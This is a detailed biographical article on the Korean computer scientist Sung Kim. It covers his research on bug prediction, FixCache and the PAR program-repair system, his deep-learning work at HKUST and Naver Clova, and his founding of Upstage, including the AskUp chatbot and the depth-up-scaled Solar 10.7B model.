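# Sung Kim (Hunkim): career from software engineering research to Upstage

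## Early internet work, doctorate and bug prediction, 1995 to 2008

Sung Kim is a South Korean computer scientist and entrepreneur, and the co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Upstage. Kim's name is spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. Research papers use "Sunghun Kim". Upstage's *Former Naver Clova Ai Head, Professor Kim Sung-Hoon* (2020), the press release that announced the company, uses "Kim Sung-Hoon" in its headline and "Kim Seong-hoon" a few lines later. The English-language Korean press also prints "Sunghoon Kim". Kim's online name, used in email and web addresses, is "Hunkim".

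### Kkachine, Nara Vision and Santa Cruz

Kim graduated from Daegu University in 1996. Kim gives the subject as electrical engineering in *Biography*, a web page from the Hong Kong years, but the Milken Institute, an American think tank, gives it as computer engineering in *Sung Kim*, a 2026 profile. The institute also lists the later doctorate as computer engineering, while Kim names a computer science department, so Kim's page is probably more reliable on both degrees.

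Kim built Kkachine at Daegu. The Milken Institute calls it "Korea's first automated search engine". In April 1996 it ran from the university's web address and covered only servers whose addresses ended in .kr. Users could choose from three kinds of search. The quickest looked only at addresses, titles and first lines. A broader one returned every site that contained the search word. An exact one required a space on either side of the word, which was a strict test because Korean attaches particles to the ends of nouns. Another Korean-language engine, Kor-Seek, was running by April 1996, so Kkachine's lead cannot have been long.

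Kim had meanwhile co-founded an internet software company, Nara Vision, in 1995. As its chief technology officer Kim led a team of 25, stayed six years and worked on KkebiMail, an email service that ran in the web browser. The Milken Institute's wording for this one is more careful: "one of Korea's first webmail services". (Asia Business Daily's *Key Developers from Naver, Rumors of 'Daum' Acquisition*, a news profile from December 2025, calls both Kkachine and KkebiMail search engines, which is wrong for the second.)

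Kim then attended graduate school at the University of California, Santa Cruz, earning a master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2006 under E. James Whitehead Jr. Kim's publication list, *Sung's Publications*, begins in 2004 with papers on systems for collaborating over WebDAV, a protocol for editing files on a web server. Kim's research turned in 2005 to how functions change their names and parameters as a program ages, and by 2006 to faults. Kim gives the thesis title as "Adaptive Bug Prediction By Analyzing Software History". Kim then took a postdoctoral post in the Program Analysis Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Michael Ernst as adviser.

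### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

Any large software project keeps a version history, a record of every change to its source code, including the author, date and message. In his research, Kim used this record as data about mistakes.

Fixes are easy to find in a project's change history because programmers write "Fixed" or "Bug" in the change message, or cite the number of a bug report, and a script can search for either. But a fix shows only where a fault was. To learn when the fault was introduced, and what else was going on in the code at the time, researchers have to find the bug-introducing change, the earlier change that created the fault.

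Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the search for a bug-introducing change with a single line of code in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*. In revision 1.42 of a file, a programmer changes line 36 from `if (foo==null)` to `if (foo!=null)`. The next line calls a function belonging to `foo`. The old test was backwards, so the program made the call only when `foo` was empty, which is when the call fails. Version-control systems can show which revision last changed each line of a file. Here it was revision 1.23, where the same line was number 15, so revision 1.23 is the bug-introducing change. If the project also has a bug database, the date of the bug report provides a further check, since a change made after the report cannot have caused that bug.

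Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller had published the basic procedure in 2005, and Kim, Zimmermann, Pan and Whitehead refined it in 2006 to reduce false matches. The procedure cannot trace a fault caused by missing code if the fix only adds new lines, because there is no old line to follow back. It also depends on programmers writing informative messages, and Kim and colleagues estimated that they could typically recover 40 to 60% of the faults in a project's bug tracker.

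### Change classification

"Classifying Software Changes: Clean or Buggy?", a 2008 article by Kim, Whitehead and Yi Zhang in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, describes how a program can learn to tell buggy changes from clean ones using past changes already labeled as one or the other. The method turns each past change into numerical features that record such things as its author, its time, the words of its message and the code itself. A standard machine-learning classifier trains on these features and the labels. It then labels each new change when a programmer submits it, while the programmer still remembers the code and can recheck it.

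The article reported an average accuracy of 78% and a recall of 60% for buggy changes across 12 open-source projects. Accuracy is the share of all changes that the classifier labelled correctly, and recall is the share of buggy changes that it identified. Recall is more telling because, in a project where 70% of changes are clean, a program that labelled every change clean would reach 70% accuracy without identifying any buggy ones.

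The results soon improved after feature selection, which discards the features that help least. *Predicting Bugs by Analyzing History*, the slides of a 2008 talk by Kim, reports an average recall of 70% and a precision of 94%, meaning that 94% of the changes the classifier flagged were buggy. These figures should be read with caution because they come from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the changes into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates. The classifier had therefore usually trained on changes made after the ones it was classifying, which would not be possible for a tool in everyday use.

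### FixCache

Kim's best-known work from these years is FixCache, which Kim, Zimmermann, Whitehead and Zeller presented in 2007. Testers and reviewers never have time to check everything, so FixCache keeps a short, constantly updated list of the files most likely to contain faults. The paper won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award, a best-paper prize at the main software engineering conferences.

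The word "cache" comes from operating systems, where it means a small, fast store for whatever the machine will probably need next. FixCache's version typically holds 10% of a project's files, or 10% of its functions when it runs at that finer level. What goes in depends on four observations about where faults occur, which Kim and colleagues call localities:

- Temporal locality: a file that had a fault recently will probably have another soon.
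- Spatial locality: so will the files near it.
- Changed-entity locality: a file that someone changed recently is likely to develop faults.
- New-entity locality: so is a file that someone has just added.

The reasoning behind temporal and spatial locality is that a programmer who misunderstands a piece of code tends to make several mistakes at once, in that piece and in whatever connects to it. "Near" has nothing to do with folders. It means that two files tend to change together:

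$$\text{distance}(e_1,e_2)=\frac{1}{\text{count}(\{e_1,e_2\})}$$

Here the count is the number of commits in which files $e_1$ and $e_2$ both changed. Four such commits give a distance of 0.25. If there are none, the distance is infinite.

The procedure then runs through the project's history in order.

1. Fill the list with the largest files, since long files tend to have more faults. This step is optional, but without it the list starts empty and the first faults are certain misses.
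2. Whenever a programmer fixes a fault, check whether the file is on the list. If it is, count a hit, otherwise a miss.
3. After a miss, trace the fix to its bug-introducing change. Load the faulty file and its nearest neighbours, using distances as they stood when the fault came in. A setting called the block size limits how many files to load.
4. Pre-fetch some files that are new or have just changed, starting with the longest, up to another limit.
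5. If the list is full, remove something. Kim and colleagues tried three rules: remove the file whose last fault is oldest, the file with the fewest changes, or the file with the fewest faults.

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. A theoretical variant, BugCache, updates the list when a fault enters the code. This is impossible in practice because nobody yet knows that the change is bad, but it let the researchers check whether the localities exist.

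A list with room for two files is enough to show the mechanism. The co-change counts for four files, A to D, come from Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues' slides *BugCache*: C has changed four times with B, once with A and never with D. A is also assumed to have changed only with C. The list starts empty, a miss loads the faulty file and one neighbour, nothing is pre-fetched, and the file with the fewest faults is removed first.

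| Fix in | Result | What happens | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Miss | Load C and its nearest neighbour, B | B, C |
| C | Hit | Nothing to load | B, C |
| A | Miss | Load A; its neighbour C is already there; B has no faults, so B goes | A, C |
| A | Hit | Nothing to load | A, C |

Two hits in four give a hit rate of 50%. If the last fix had been in B, which had just dropped off the list, the rate would have been 25%.

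Kim and colleagues tested the method on seven open-source projects with more than 200,000 revisions in total: the Apache web server, Subversion, PostgreSQL, Mozilla, jEdit, Columba and Eclipse. With 10% of the files on the list, the hit rate was 73 to 95%, depending on the project. For functions, it was 46 to 72%. An earlier model by Ostrand and colleagues needed 20% of the files to cover 71 to 93% of faults.

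These are best-case figures, though. For each project, the researchers tried about 1,300 combinations of settings, varying the block size and pre-fetch limit in steps of 5% of the cache size under each of the three removal rules, and reported the best result. They measured the hit rate on the same history they had used to choose the settings. A manager has to choose settings before the faults appear, and the combination that worked best for the last five years may work less well for the next year. A fair test would choose the settings using the early part of a project's history and measure the hit rate on the rest.

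The slides also give hit rates for one fixed group of settings across all seven projects, so the effect of the tuning can be estimated. With those settings, the hit rates for files ranged from 67 to 93% and averaged about 79%, compared with about 84% after tuning. For functions, the average differed by less than two points. Tuning therefore inflated the hit rates modestly, but most of FixCache's success does not depend on it.

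The breakdown of hits supports the theory less well, because much of the method contributed little. For functions in the Apache project, temporal locality accounted for 59% of hits in the BugCache variant, and spatial locality and the initial load of long functions for 18% each. Changed-entity locality contributed 4% and new-entity locality 1%. At the file level, the best setting for every project turned pre-fetching off.

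### Later tests

Rahman, Posnett and colleagues (2011) asked in *BugCache for Inspections* how much effort FixCache would save someone who has to read the code. They rebuilt it at file level and ran it on five projects: Apache again, the image editor Gimp, the file manager Nautilus, the email program Evolution and the search library Lucene. Their version reached hit rates of roughly 60 to 80%, in line with other re-implementations and somewhat below the 2007 figures.

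Rahman and colleagues mainly objected that the hit rate treats all files alike. FixCache favours long files, so the ten per cent of files on its list held two to three times that share of the project's lines and took more reading to inspect. The listed files contained more faults per line than the rest, so an inspector would still gain by starting with them. But when Rahman and colleagues counted only files that were new or had changed since the last fix, which are the ones a sensible inspector would read, the advantage nearly disappeared, and for Evolution and Nautilus it sometimes reversed.

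They then compared FixCache with a very simple method, which ranks files by the number of bugs already fixed in them and reads from the top until 20% of the lines are covered. For each method, they plotted the share of faults found against the share of lines read and measured the area under the curve up to the 20% mark. Even with its best removal rule and its files in the most favourable order, FixCache beat the simple ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Apache, where the difference was small. Switching spatial locality and pre-fetching on or off made no significant difference on any project. Rahman and colleagues concluded that most of FixCache's predictive power comes from the tendency of files with a recent bug fix to contain more bugs. The breakdown from 2007 had suggested the same.

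Rahman and colleagues limit this result to reading code. For choosing which tests to run, file length matters less and the hit rate is a reasonable measure. They cite a trial by Wikstrand and colleagues in which FixCache picked tests for an industrial embedded system and reached weekly hit rates of 50 to 80%.

Google then tried bug prediction with its own programmers, using the simple ranking from Rahman and colleagues rather than FixCache. The ranking took little computation, and a programmer could see at once why a file was on the list. *What's the problem?* (Lewis and Ou, 2011), the Google engineers' account of the project, cites FixCache as evidence that prediction from version history works, but identifies the algorithm they built as Rahman's. *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) also identifies it as Rahman's.

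Google's teams complained that the first version still listed files they had already repaired. This happened because predictions based on running totals of past faults adapt slowly, as Kim and colleagues had warned in their 2007 paper. Lewis and Ou responded by weighting each fix by its age, so that the weight of older fixes approached zero. The tool then showed a warning whenever a reviewer opened a file ranked in the top 10%.

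*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013), which Kim's doctoral adviser, Whitehead, co-wrote, reports "no identifiable change in developer behavior" after the deployment. FixCache was part of an earlier stage of the study. According to Peters (2013), in a review with the same title, volunteers at Google looked at lists from two versions of FixCache and from the simple ranking. Their comments produced three requirements for a useful predictor: it should give its reasons, favour current problems over old ones, and tell the programmer what to do, which the deployed tool failed to do.

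*Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes a writer of the Google post on why the company switched the tool off. A warning that a file is probably buggy, without showing where, leaves the programmer nothing to fix, and the warning could remain even after a repair. Some teams liked the reports for planning clean-up work, but across the company "it just seemed to frustrate, so it was turned down". Google never ran this test on FixCache, but FixCache also lists suspect files without instructions, and there is little reason to think that programmers would have welcomed it more.

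The same engineer thought that the future of such predictions lay in feeding them to other programs. Kim had suggested something similar in 2008. At MIT, Kim, Shay Artzi and Ernst had built ReCrash, which monitors a program as it runs and, after a crash, produces a test case that reproduces it, so that developers can find the cause and check the repair. The monitoring slowed programs by 13 to 64%. In the 2008 slides, Kim proposed using BugCache to choose what to monitor. If 10% of a program's modules account for 70% of its crashes, ReCrash could monitor only those modules and slow the program by only 1 to 6%. That range is a projection, roughly a tenth of the full slowdown, and the slides include no trial of the idea. Another MIT project tried to repair software automatically after its release. Its paper, "Automatically patching errors in deployed software", appeared in October 2009 at the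 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP), with Kim second among fourteen authors. By then Kim had left MIT. The 2008 slides already list Kim's affiliation as Seoul National University, and in 2009 Kim became a professor in Hong Kong.

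## Professor in Hong Kong and head of Naver's Clova AI, 2009 to 2020

At HKUST Kim set up a research group that continued to study the records programmers leave behind. Some of its papers addressed weaknesses in defect prediction. ReLink (2011) recovers missing links between bug reports and the changes that fixed them. "Transfer Defect Learning" (2013) and "Heterogeneous Defect Prediction" (2015), both written with the doctoral student Jaechang Nam, use data from other projects to predict defects in projects with too little history of their own. REMI, an industry paper from 2015, used prediction to make testing more efficient. Kim cites it as showing that defect prediction is useful in practice, and mentions Samsung.

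Kim also wrote papers on software crashes. A summer at Microsoft Research in 2010 led to one on combining many crash reports into one graph. With the doctoral student Ning Chen, Kim returned to the problem of reproducing crashes, which ReCrash had addressed. Their system, STAR, starts from the stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program failed.

### PAR: repairs modelled on human patches

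The group then moved from predicting faults to repairing them. *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2013) presented PAR (Pattern-based Automatic program Repair), a system that tries to write the fix itself. The paper's first author is Dongsun Kim, then a postdoctoral researcher in the group, and Sung Kim is the last of its four authors.

The leading tool at the time was GenProg, which Weimer and colleagues had introduced in 2009. GenProg starts with a program that fails at least one test. It adds, removes or replaces statements at random, runs the tests on each variant, and repeats until a variant passes them all. In a 2012 trial, it found patches that passed all the tests for 55 of 105 bugs, mostly by shuffling code already in the program.

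A patch can pass every test and still be bad. In Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter, one line looked up an entry in a list without checking that the position existed, so the program crashed when the position was invalid. The human programmer added a check for a position of −1. GenProg replaced the lookup with a default value, so the program no longer read the list even when the position was valid. PAR kept the lookup and added a check that the position was within the list.

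PAR's edits are based on patches written by people. The researchers collected 62,656 patches from the history of Eclipse JDT, a set of Java programming tools. They used software to group patches that changed how the code used its objects in the same way, then examined the groups by hand to find the cause of each bug and how the patch removed it. Eight patterns, such as changing a branch condition or passing a different parameter to a function, covered almost 30% of the patches. The researchers wrote ten fix templates from these patterns.

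A template is an editing script with three steps. The one called Null Pointer Checker, for crashes caused by using an object that does not exist, works like this:

1. List every object that the suspect statement refers to.
2. If there are none, stop, because the template does not apply.
3. Put the statement inside an `if` that first checks that each of those objects exists.

For another Rhino bug, the suspect statement was `state.parens[i].length = 0`. The template found two objects in it and added the condition `state != null && state.parens[i] != null`.

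PAR decides where to edit by comparing which statements the passing and failing tests execute. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a value of 1.0 and is open to editing in every round. A statement that both kinds execute gets 0.1 and is open to editing in about one round in ten. All other statements get zero. PAR keeps a population of 40 program variants, applies templates to them, counts how many tests each variant passes, and carries the better ones into the next round. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten rounds or eight hours.

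Kim and colleagues ran both tools 100 times on each of 119 real bugs from six Java projects, 23,800 runs in all. "Fixed" in the table means the patch passed all available tests.

| Project | Bugs | Fixed by GenProg | Fixed by PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| AspectJ | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| log4j | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Math | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| Lang | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Collections | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 119 | 16 | 27 |

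PAR's lead comes entirely from AspectJ and log4j, where GenProg fixed nothing. On the other four projects combined, GenProg fixed 16 bugs and PAR fixed 13. The tools tended to fix different bugs, with only five in common. Of the 92 bugs PAR did not fix, 66 matched no template, and 26 needed a condition PAR could not construct from the surrounding code.

### Which patches people accept

Since every successful patch had passed the tests, the researchers asked people to judge quality. In the first study, 17 graduate students and 68 developers ranked three unlabelled patches for each of the five bugs that both PAR and GenProg had fixed. One patch was by a human, one by PAR and one by GenProg. With 1 as the best rank, the students' averages were 1.57 for PAR, 1.72 for the human patches and 2.67 for GenProg. The developers' averages, in the same order, were 1.82, 1.81 and 2.36. In both groups,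 PAR's lead over GenProg was statistically significant, but its difference from the human patches was not.

The paper opens with GenProg's patch for the Rhino list bug as an example of a nonsensical patch that developers would reject. The students ranked that patch well below PAR's, but the developers ranked it above PAR's, at 2.00 against 2.40. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have liked the default value.

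A second study covered all 43 patches. In it, 168 people gave 965 answers, each comparing a machine-generated patch with the human patch for the same bug. They judged PAR's patch acceptable, alone or together with the human one, in 305 of 621 answers (49%), and GenProg's in 108 of 344 (31%). They preferred PAR's patch to the human one in 21% of answers and GenProg's in 20%, so nearly all of PAR's advantage came from people who found both patches acceptable.

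### Monperrus's critique

In 2014, Martin Monperrus, a program repair researcher at the University of Lille, published a long rebuttal, *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*. The PAR paper had described an earlier catalogue of repair patterns by Martinez and Monperrus as too abstract for generating patches. Monperrus accepts that templates can fix some common bugs and objects mainly to the evaluation.

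Monperrus's first complaint is that the paper never specifies which classes of bug PAR is for. If PAR can handle classes A and B and GenProg can handle B and C, a test set made up mostly of A will favour PAR, whatever the merits of the two methods. The uneven results across projects make this a serious worry, as does the mix of bugs. The PAR paper's 119 bugs include 26 that had been used to evaluate an earlier repair tool, PACHIKA. PAR fixed 15 of those 26 but only 12 of the other 93, so a different mix could easily have produced a different score. Monperrus also asked the researchers which template had fixed which bug, but they had lost the record. When his group tried to reproduce the 27 repairs, most seemed to come from the same few templates, especially Null Pointer Checker and the ones that edit conditions.

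Monperrus also doubts that the volunteers could judge the patches. None of them had worked on the programs, and understanding a bug in unfamiliar code is hard, so in his view they were rating whether a patch "looks good". This criticism is somewhat harsh on the first study, whose participants had a detailed explanation of each bug, a link to the bug report and no time limit. But students and developers reached opposite verdicts on the Rhino patch, which supports him, since a stable measure of quality should not depend so much on who is asked.

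The third disagreement is about what repair is for. A programmer who maintains a patch needs to understand it, but a system that patches itself while running, to avoid a crash, can use code that no human would write. Monperrus thinks that PAR's study made human-looking code a requirement in both cases, and that researchers would do better to improve the tests. But even good tests may not show which patch is better. Suppose a program fails when `x` is 2, and no test covers smaller values. One patch acts only when `x` equals 2, another when `x` is 2 or less. The first changes less, while the second avoids a special case, and Monperrus's group could not agree which to prefer.

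Monperrus thanks all four PAR researchers, and Dongsun Kim in particular for comments on the criticism, which he calls "a scientific debate in a very noble form". Later in 2014, Sung Kim's group published a human study of generated patches as debugging aids, a use for which Monperrus had agreed that readability matters.

The test results and surveys do not establish how many of PAR's 27 patches were correct. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) examined 84 patches from Java repair experiments by hand and found correct fixes for only nine bugs. Incorrect and even trivial patches had passed because the tests specified too little. That study used other bugs, so its rate does not carry over to PAR, but 27 should be read as the number of bugs for which PAR's patches passed the tests. The surveys support the narrower claim that reviewers find edits modelled on human patches more acceptable than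 random ones.

### Awards

Kim lists four ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Awards. FixCache and PAR won at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), in 2007 and 2013. The other two papers are about crashes. "Predicting Recurring Crash Stacks", by Hyunmin Seo and Kim, won at the Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE) in 2012. "CrashLocator", by Rongxin Wu, Hongyu Zhang, Shing-Chi Cheung and Kim, won at the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) in 2014. It uses crash records to find the fault responsible. Upstage describes all four as prizes for bug prediction and automatic code generation, which fits only the two ICSE papers well. Kim also received Microsoft Software Innovation Awards in 2010 and 2011 and a Google Faculty Research Award in 2011.

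The Milken Institute also credits Kim with two awards for the most influential paper of ten years earlier, but doesn't name the papers. One award went to "Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful... Really?", a 2008 paper by Nicolas Bettenburg, Rahul Premraj, Thomas Zimmermann and Kim, which ICSME's *Award Winners* (2018) lists as the most influential from the 2008 software maintenance conference. Open-source projects commonly regarded repeated reports of the same bug as a serious nuisance. Kim and his co-authors found that few developers agreed, and that the extra details in duplicates helped them fix bugs faster, so they proposed merging the reports.

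### From code search to deep learning

Kim had worked on code search since 2009 with Jinhan Kim, Seung-won Hwang and others, and the same problem partly led his group to deep learning. His doctoral student Xiaodong Gu, with Zhang and colleagues, built DeepAPI (*Deep API Learning*, 2016), which takes a request in English, such as "parse XML files", and returns the library functions to call, in order. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library offers to programmers, and a large library can have thousands.

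Search tools of the time mostly matched keywords and ignored word order. SWIM, the closest rival, had trouble distinguishing "convert int to string" from "convert string to int". Gu and colleagues treated the task as translation from English into sequences of function calls.

A translation system needs pairs of matching sentences, which they extracted from 442,928 Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Programmers often put a comment above a function to explain what it does. They used the comment's first sentence as the English half of each pair and the function's calls to Java's standard library as the other half. For example, one comment describes copying bytes from a large input stream to an output stream, and the matching calls read from the first and write to the second. This produced about seven million pairs without hand labelling.

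DeepAPI consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The first turns the words of the request into vectors. The second generates the calls, choosing each according to the request and the calls it has already produced:

$$\Pr(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},c_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the call at position $t$, and $c_t$ is a weighted summary of the request. The weights change with each call, so the word "file" can matter more than "default" when the network is generating a call that opens a file. Gu and colleagues also gave each call $y$ an importance of $\log(N/n_y)$, where $N$ is the number of sequences in the training data and $n_y$ is the number that contain the call. This lowers the importance of common calls, such as writing to a log, that reveal little about the task.

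After training DeepAPI for 240 hours, they tested it on 10,000 pairs held back from the data. It scored 54.42 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a reference. SWIM scored 19.90, and a code search combined with pattern mining scored 11.97. The test requests, like the training data, were programmers' comments, which may not resemble the way people search. They also tried 30 queries from real search logs and related research. On average, the first relevant answer came at position 1.6, and 80% of the top five answers were relevant. Although 30 queries is a small sample, the two tests together are good evidence that the network had learned more than keyword matching.

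A second paper in this line, "Deep Code Search", followed in 2018. *On the Effectiveness of Pretrained Models for API Learning* (2022) compares the newer pretrained models with DeepAPI, which it groups with systems that learn only from data for the task at hand.

In South Korea, Kim became better known for teaching. "Deep Learning for Everyone" is a free online course in Korean, aimed at a wider public than Kim's students in Hong Kong. In December 2020, Kim's own company, Upstage (2020), reported more than six million views across the whole course, so the number of learners must be much smaller. There is also evidence of the course's reputation from outside Upstage: KAIST (2022), a South Korean science and technology university, introduced Kim to a student audience as known for the deep learning lectures.

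### Clova AI

In 2017 Kim became the founding head of Clova AI, the AI research and development organisation of Naver, the South Korean internet company. The Milken Institute credits Kim with designing large-scale projects there but doesn't name any. According to Upstage, the team grew from 3 people to 150 under Kim, so recruiting and organising must have been a large part of the job.

Its work included Clova OCR, which reads text in images. Hwalsuk Lee, who led Naver's computer vision team and later co-founded Upstage with Kim, told the KAIST audience that this work had led to eleven papers and first place in an international competition.

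Clova also produced well-known research on image generation. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that changes chosen features of a photograph, such as hair colour or facial expression. The paper appeared at a major computer vision conference in 2018. Kim is fifth of its six authors, all of whom list Clova as an affiliation. The author order gives no reason to think that the central idea was Kim's.

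StarGAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Earlier systems needed a separate generator for every change from one type of image to another, which meant $k(k-1)$ generators for $k$ types, or twelve for only four. StarGAN has a single generator, which receives the photograph together with a label for the desired type. Its training minimises the sum

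$$L_G=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{cls}}L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term penalises images that the discriminator can recognise as fake, and the second penalises images that do not fit the requested label. The third preserves the rest of the picture by making the generator turn its output back into the original type and measuring how far the result differs from the original photograph. In the experiments $\lambda_{\text{cls}}$ was 1 and $\lambda_{\text{rec}}$ was 10.

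One generator can also learn from collections with different labels. CelebA, with 202,599 pictures of celebrities, has labels for hair, gender and age but none for emotions such as anger. RaFD, with 4,824 pictures of 67 people, has emotion labels. Choi and colleagues added a code to the label to specify which collection's labels apply, so the generator could learn expressions from RaFD and apply them to faces from CelebA. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes StarGAN's image quality as excellent but notes that StarGAN changes only local areas of a picture and gives one fixed result for each photograph and label. A successor, StarGAN v2, replaced the labels with codes for different styles, so one photograph could have several versions.

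Kim kept the link with HKUST, and the StarGAN paper lists Kim under both HKUST and Naver. The Milken Institute's 2026 profile describes Kim as a professor at HKUST since 2009, "currently on leave". HKUST's staff page *Sung Hun KIM*, still online in July 2026, gives the more exact title of associate professor. The page does not mention leave, but its biography also omits Naver and Upstage, so it is a poor guide to what Kim does now.

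At Naver, Kim met companies that wanted to use AI but could not. According to Upstage's account of its founding, most of them had plenty of data and their own IT departments, but no experience applying AI to a business. Upstage went on to sell help with this, so it had a commercial interest in describing the problem that way. Kim left Naver in 2020 to start the company.

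## Founding Upstage and building the first Solar models, 2020 to mid-2025

Kim founded Upstage in October 2020 with two colleagues from Naver. Hwalsuk Lee, from the computer vision team, became chief technology officer. Lucy Park (Park Eun-jeong), the chief science officer, had led the team that built the models for Papago, Naver's translation service. According to The Asia Business Daily's *The AI Boom Has Arrived... Don't Chase the Future*, a 2023 profile of Park, the three wanted to sell AI technology itself instead of developing it for individual Naver services. Park also took charge of personnel, and Lee took charge of finances.

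### Consulting and the AI Pack

The company's stated mission is "Making AI Beneficial". At first this meant consulting and teaching. Upstage offered to find the parts of a client's business where AI could help, build the basic models and train the client's staff. More than 100 companies asked for advice within a year, and Upstage found that they mostly needed software that reads documents, software that recommends products, and search that works by meaning. It turned these into a product called AI Pack, for companies without AI programmers. In September 2021 investors led by Company K Partners and SoftBank Ventures put in 31.6 billion won, which Upstage (2021) planned to spend mainly on hiring developers for AI Pack. The company also ran courses for AI developers with the Naver Connect Foundation and helped build KLUE, a free set of tests for AI systems that work in Korean.

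One early client was Brandi, a fashion shopping app. Upstage said that clicks and purchases as much as doubled in a trial there. After Brandi adopted the software, purchases per product shown rose by nearly 60%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Finding the Latest Information with ChatGPT... Upstage*. The second figure is the better guide, since "as much as" describes only the best result. Hanwha Life Insurance used the document reader on medical receipts and saved 82% in time and cost, according to the same article.

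Upstage took in 8.8 billion won in its first eight months, all from consulting, which is hard to expand without finding more experts. Its sales for all of 2022 were only 6 billion won, and it described 2023 as its first year of selling products.

Everyone at Upstage has worked remotely since the founding, and the staff grew to 160 in under three years. Hiring was slow, partly because Kim conducts the final interviews, asking candidates in depth about their research and judging whether they suit the company. The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that hiring a single developer could take six months to a year.

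Many of the early recruits competed on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. Upstage counts 11 Kaggle gold medals as the company's and names the employees who won several of them. The newspaper's 2023 article on Upstage mistakenly credits all 11 to Sung Kim personally. Sanghoon Kim, a founding team member who already ranked twelfth in the world on Kaggle, later led the development of Upstage's language models.

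### AskUp

In March 2023 Upstage released AskUp, a chatbot inside KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. The Asia Business Daily reports that Kim built it over a weekend. Upstage (2023) says that it began as an "AI intern" for the company's staff, and that Kim wanted the public to have it because he thought a country's competitiveness would depend on everyone using AI.

AskUp could read text in pictures, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. When a user sent a photograph, Upstage's text recognition extracted the words. AskUp then passed them to ChatGPT with the user's question and some extra instructions, and ChatGPT wrote the answer. For example, a user could photograph a Japanese clothing label and ask in Korean how to wash the garment.

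AskUp, which ran on OpenAI's language model, had more than 350,000 users after 18 days and a million by mid-May, when Upstage held its first press briefing. The Asia Business Daily's *Answering All the World's Questions* reports that Kim said at the briefing that Upstage had learned from AskUp how much people enjoy chat, and that many services besides search could run through chat.

### From Llama to Solar

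In June 2023 eight Upstage employees, not including Sung Kim, formed a task force to find out whether the company could train its own Korean language model. Two of them describe the work in a staff interview, Upstage's *Starview Vol 9 Achieving World No 1 in LLM Performance*. Lee and one colleague managed the group, and Sanghoon Kim led the model development.

They practised on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Their first entries were Llama models, whose trained parameters Meta had released and which Upstage had trained further. In August the larger one averaged 72.3, and KED Global (2023) reported that this beat the 71.9 scored by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. Around the same time Upstage started the "1T Club" to collect a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Korean text, because the team could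 not find enough online that it had permission to use.

Solar 10.7B followed on 14 December 2023. Its name refers to its 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Upstage designed it to be small enough for a company to run privately and train further on its own data. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and its licence allowed commercial use.

Upstage started with the parameters of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral AI, then enlarged the model and trained it further to make Solar. Lee Jae-lim, in *Korean LLM Solar tops ranking of best open source models*, called Solar the first "in-house" model by a Korean company to lead the ranking, but it was only partly in-house.

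### Depth up-scaling

The method of enlargement, depth up-scaling, is the main technical idea in the model's paper, by Dahyun Kim, Chanjun Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*. A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. Mistral 7B has 32. To build a taller stack without starting again, the researchers did the following:

1. Take a trained model with $n$ layers and copy it. Here $n=32$.
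2. Remove the last $m$ layers from the original and the first $m$ from the copy. With $m=8$, this leaves layers 1 to 24 of the original and layers 9 to 32 of the copy.
3. Put the copy on top of the original. The new model has $s=2(n-m)=48$ layers, with layers 9 to 24 appearing twice.
4. Train the whole model on more text.

The third step makes the model worse at first. In Mistral 7B, layer 9 is trained to work on the output of layer 8. In the joined model, the second copy of layer 9 instead receives the output of layer 24, which has passed through sixteen more layers. When Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, joined two copies of Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.33 to 9.01 before any further training.

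Removing the middle layers limits the damage. The size of the mismatch is the gap between the numbers of the two layers that meet at the join:

$$d=|(m+1)-(n-m)|$$

Neighbouring layers in an ordinary model are 1 apart. Stacking two whole 32-layer copies ($m=0$) would put layer 1 directly after layer 32, a gap of 31. Removing 8 layers from each copy where they join ($m=8$) reduces the gap to 15. Removing 16 ($m=16$) reduces it to 1 but just recreates the original 32-layer model, so narrowing the gap means ending up with fewer layers.

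Further training can repair the join because the rest of the stack is in its usual order. The layers on either side can adjust to each other, and Dahyun Kim and colleagues saw performance recover quickly. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with other values of $m$. They chose $m = 8$ because of their hardware and acknowledge that they don't know whether it was the best choice.

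Depth up-scaling was attractive because it was simple: it produces an ordinary model with more layers. The main alternative, mixture of experts, adds parallel sub-networks and a component that chooses among them, and it needs special software to run efficiently. According to the paper, a Hugging Face user had independently joined two copies of Mistral 7B in the same way as Upstage.

### The scores of December 2023

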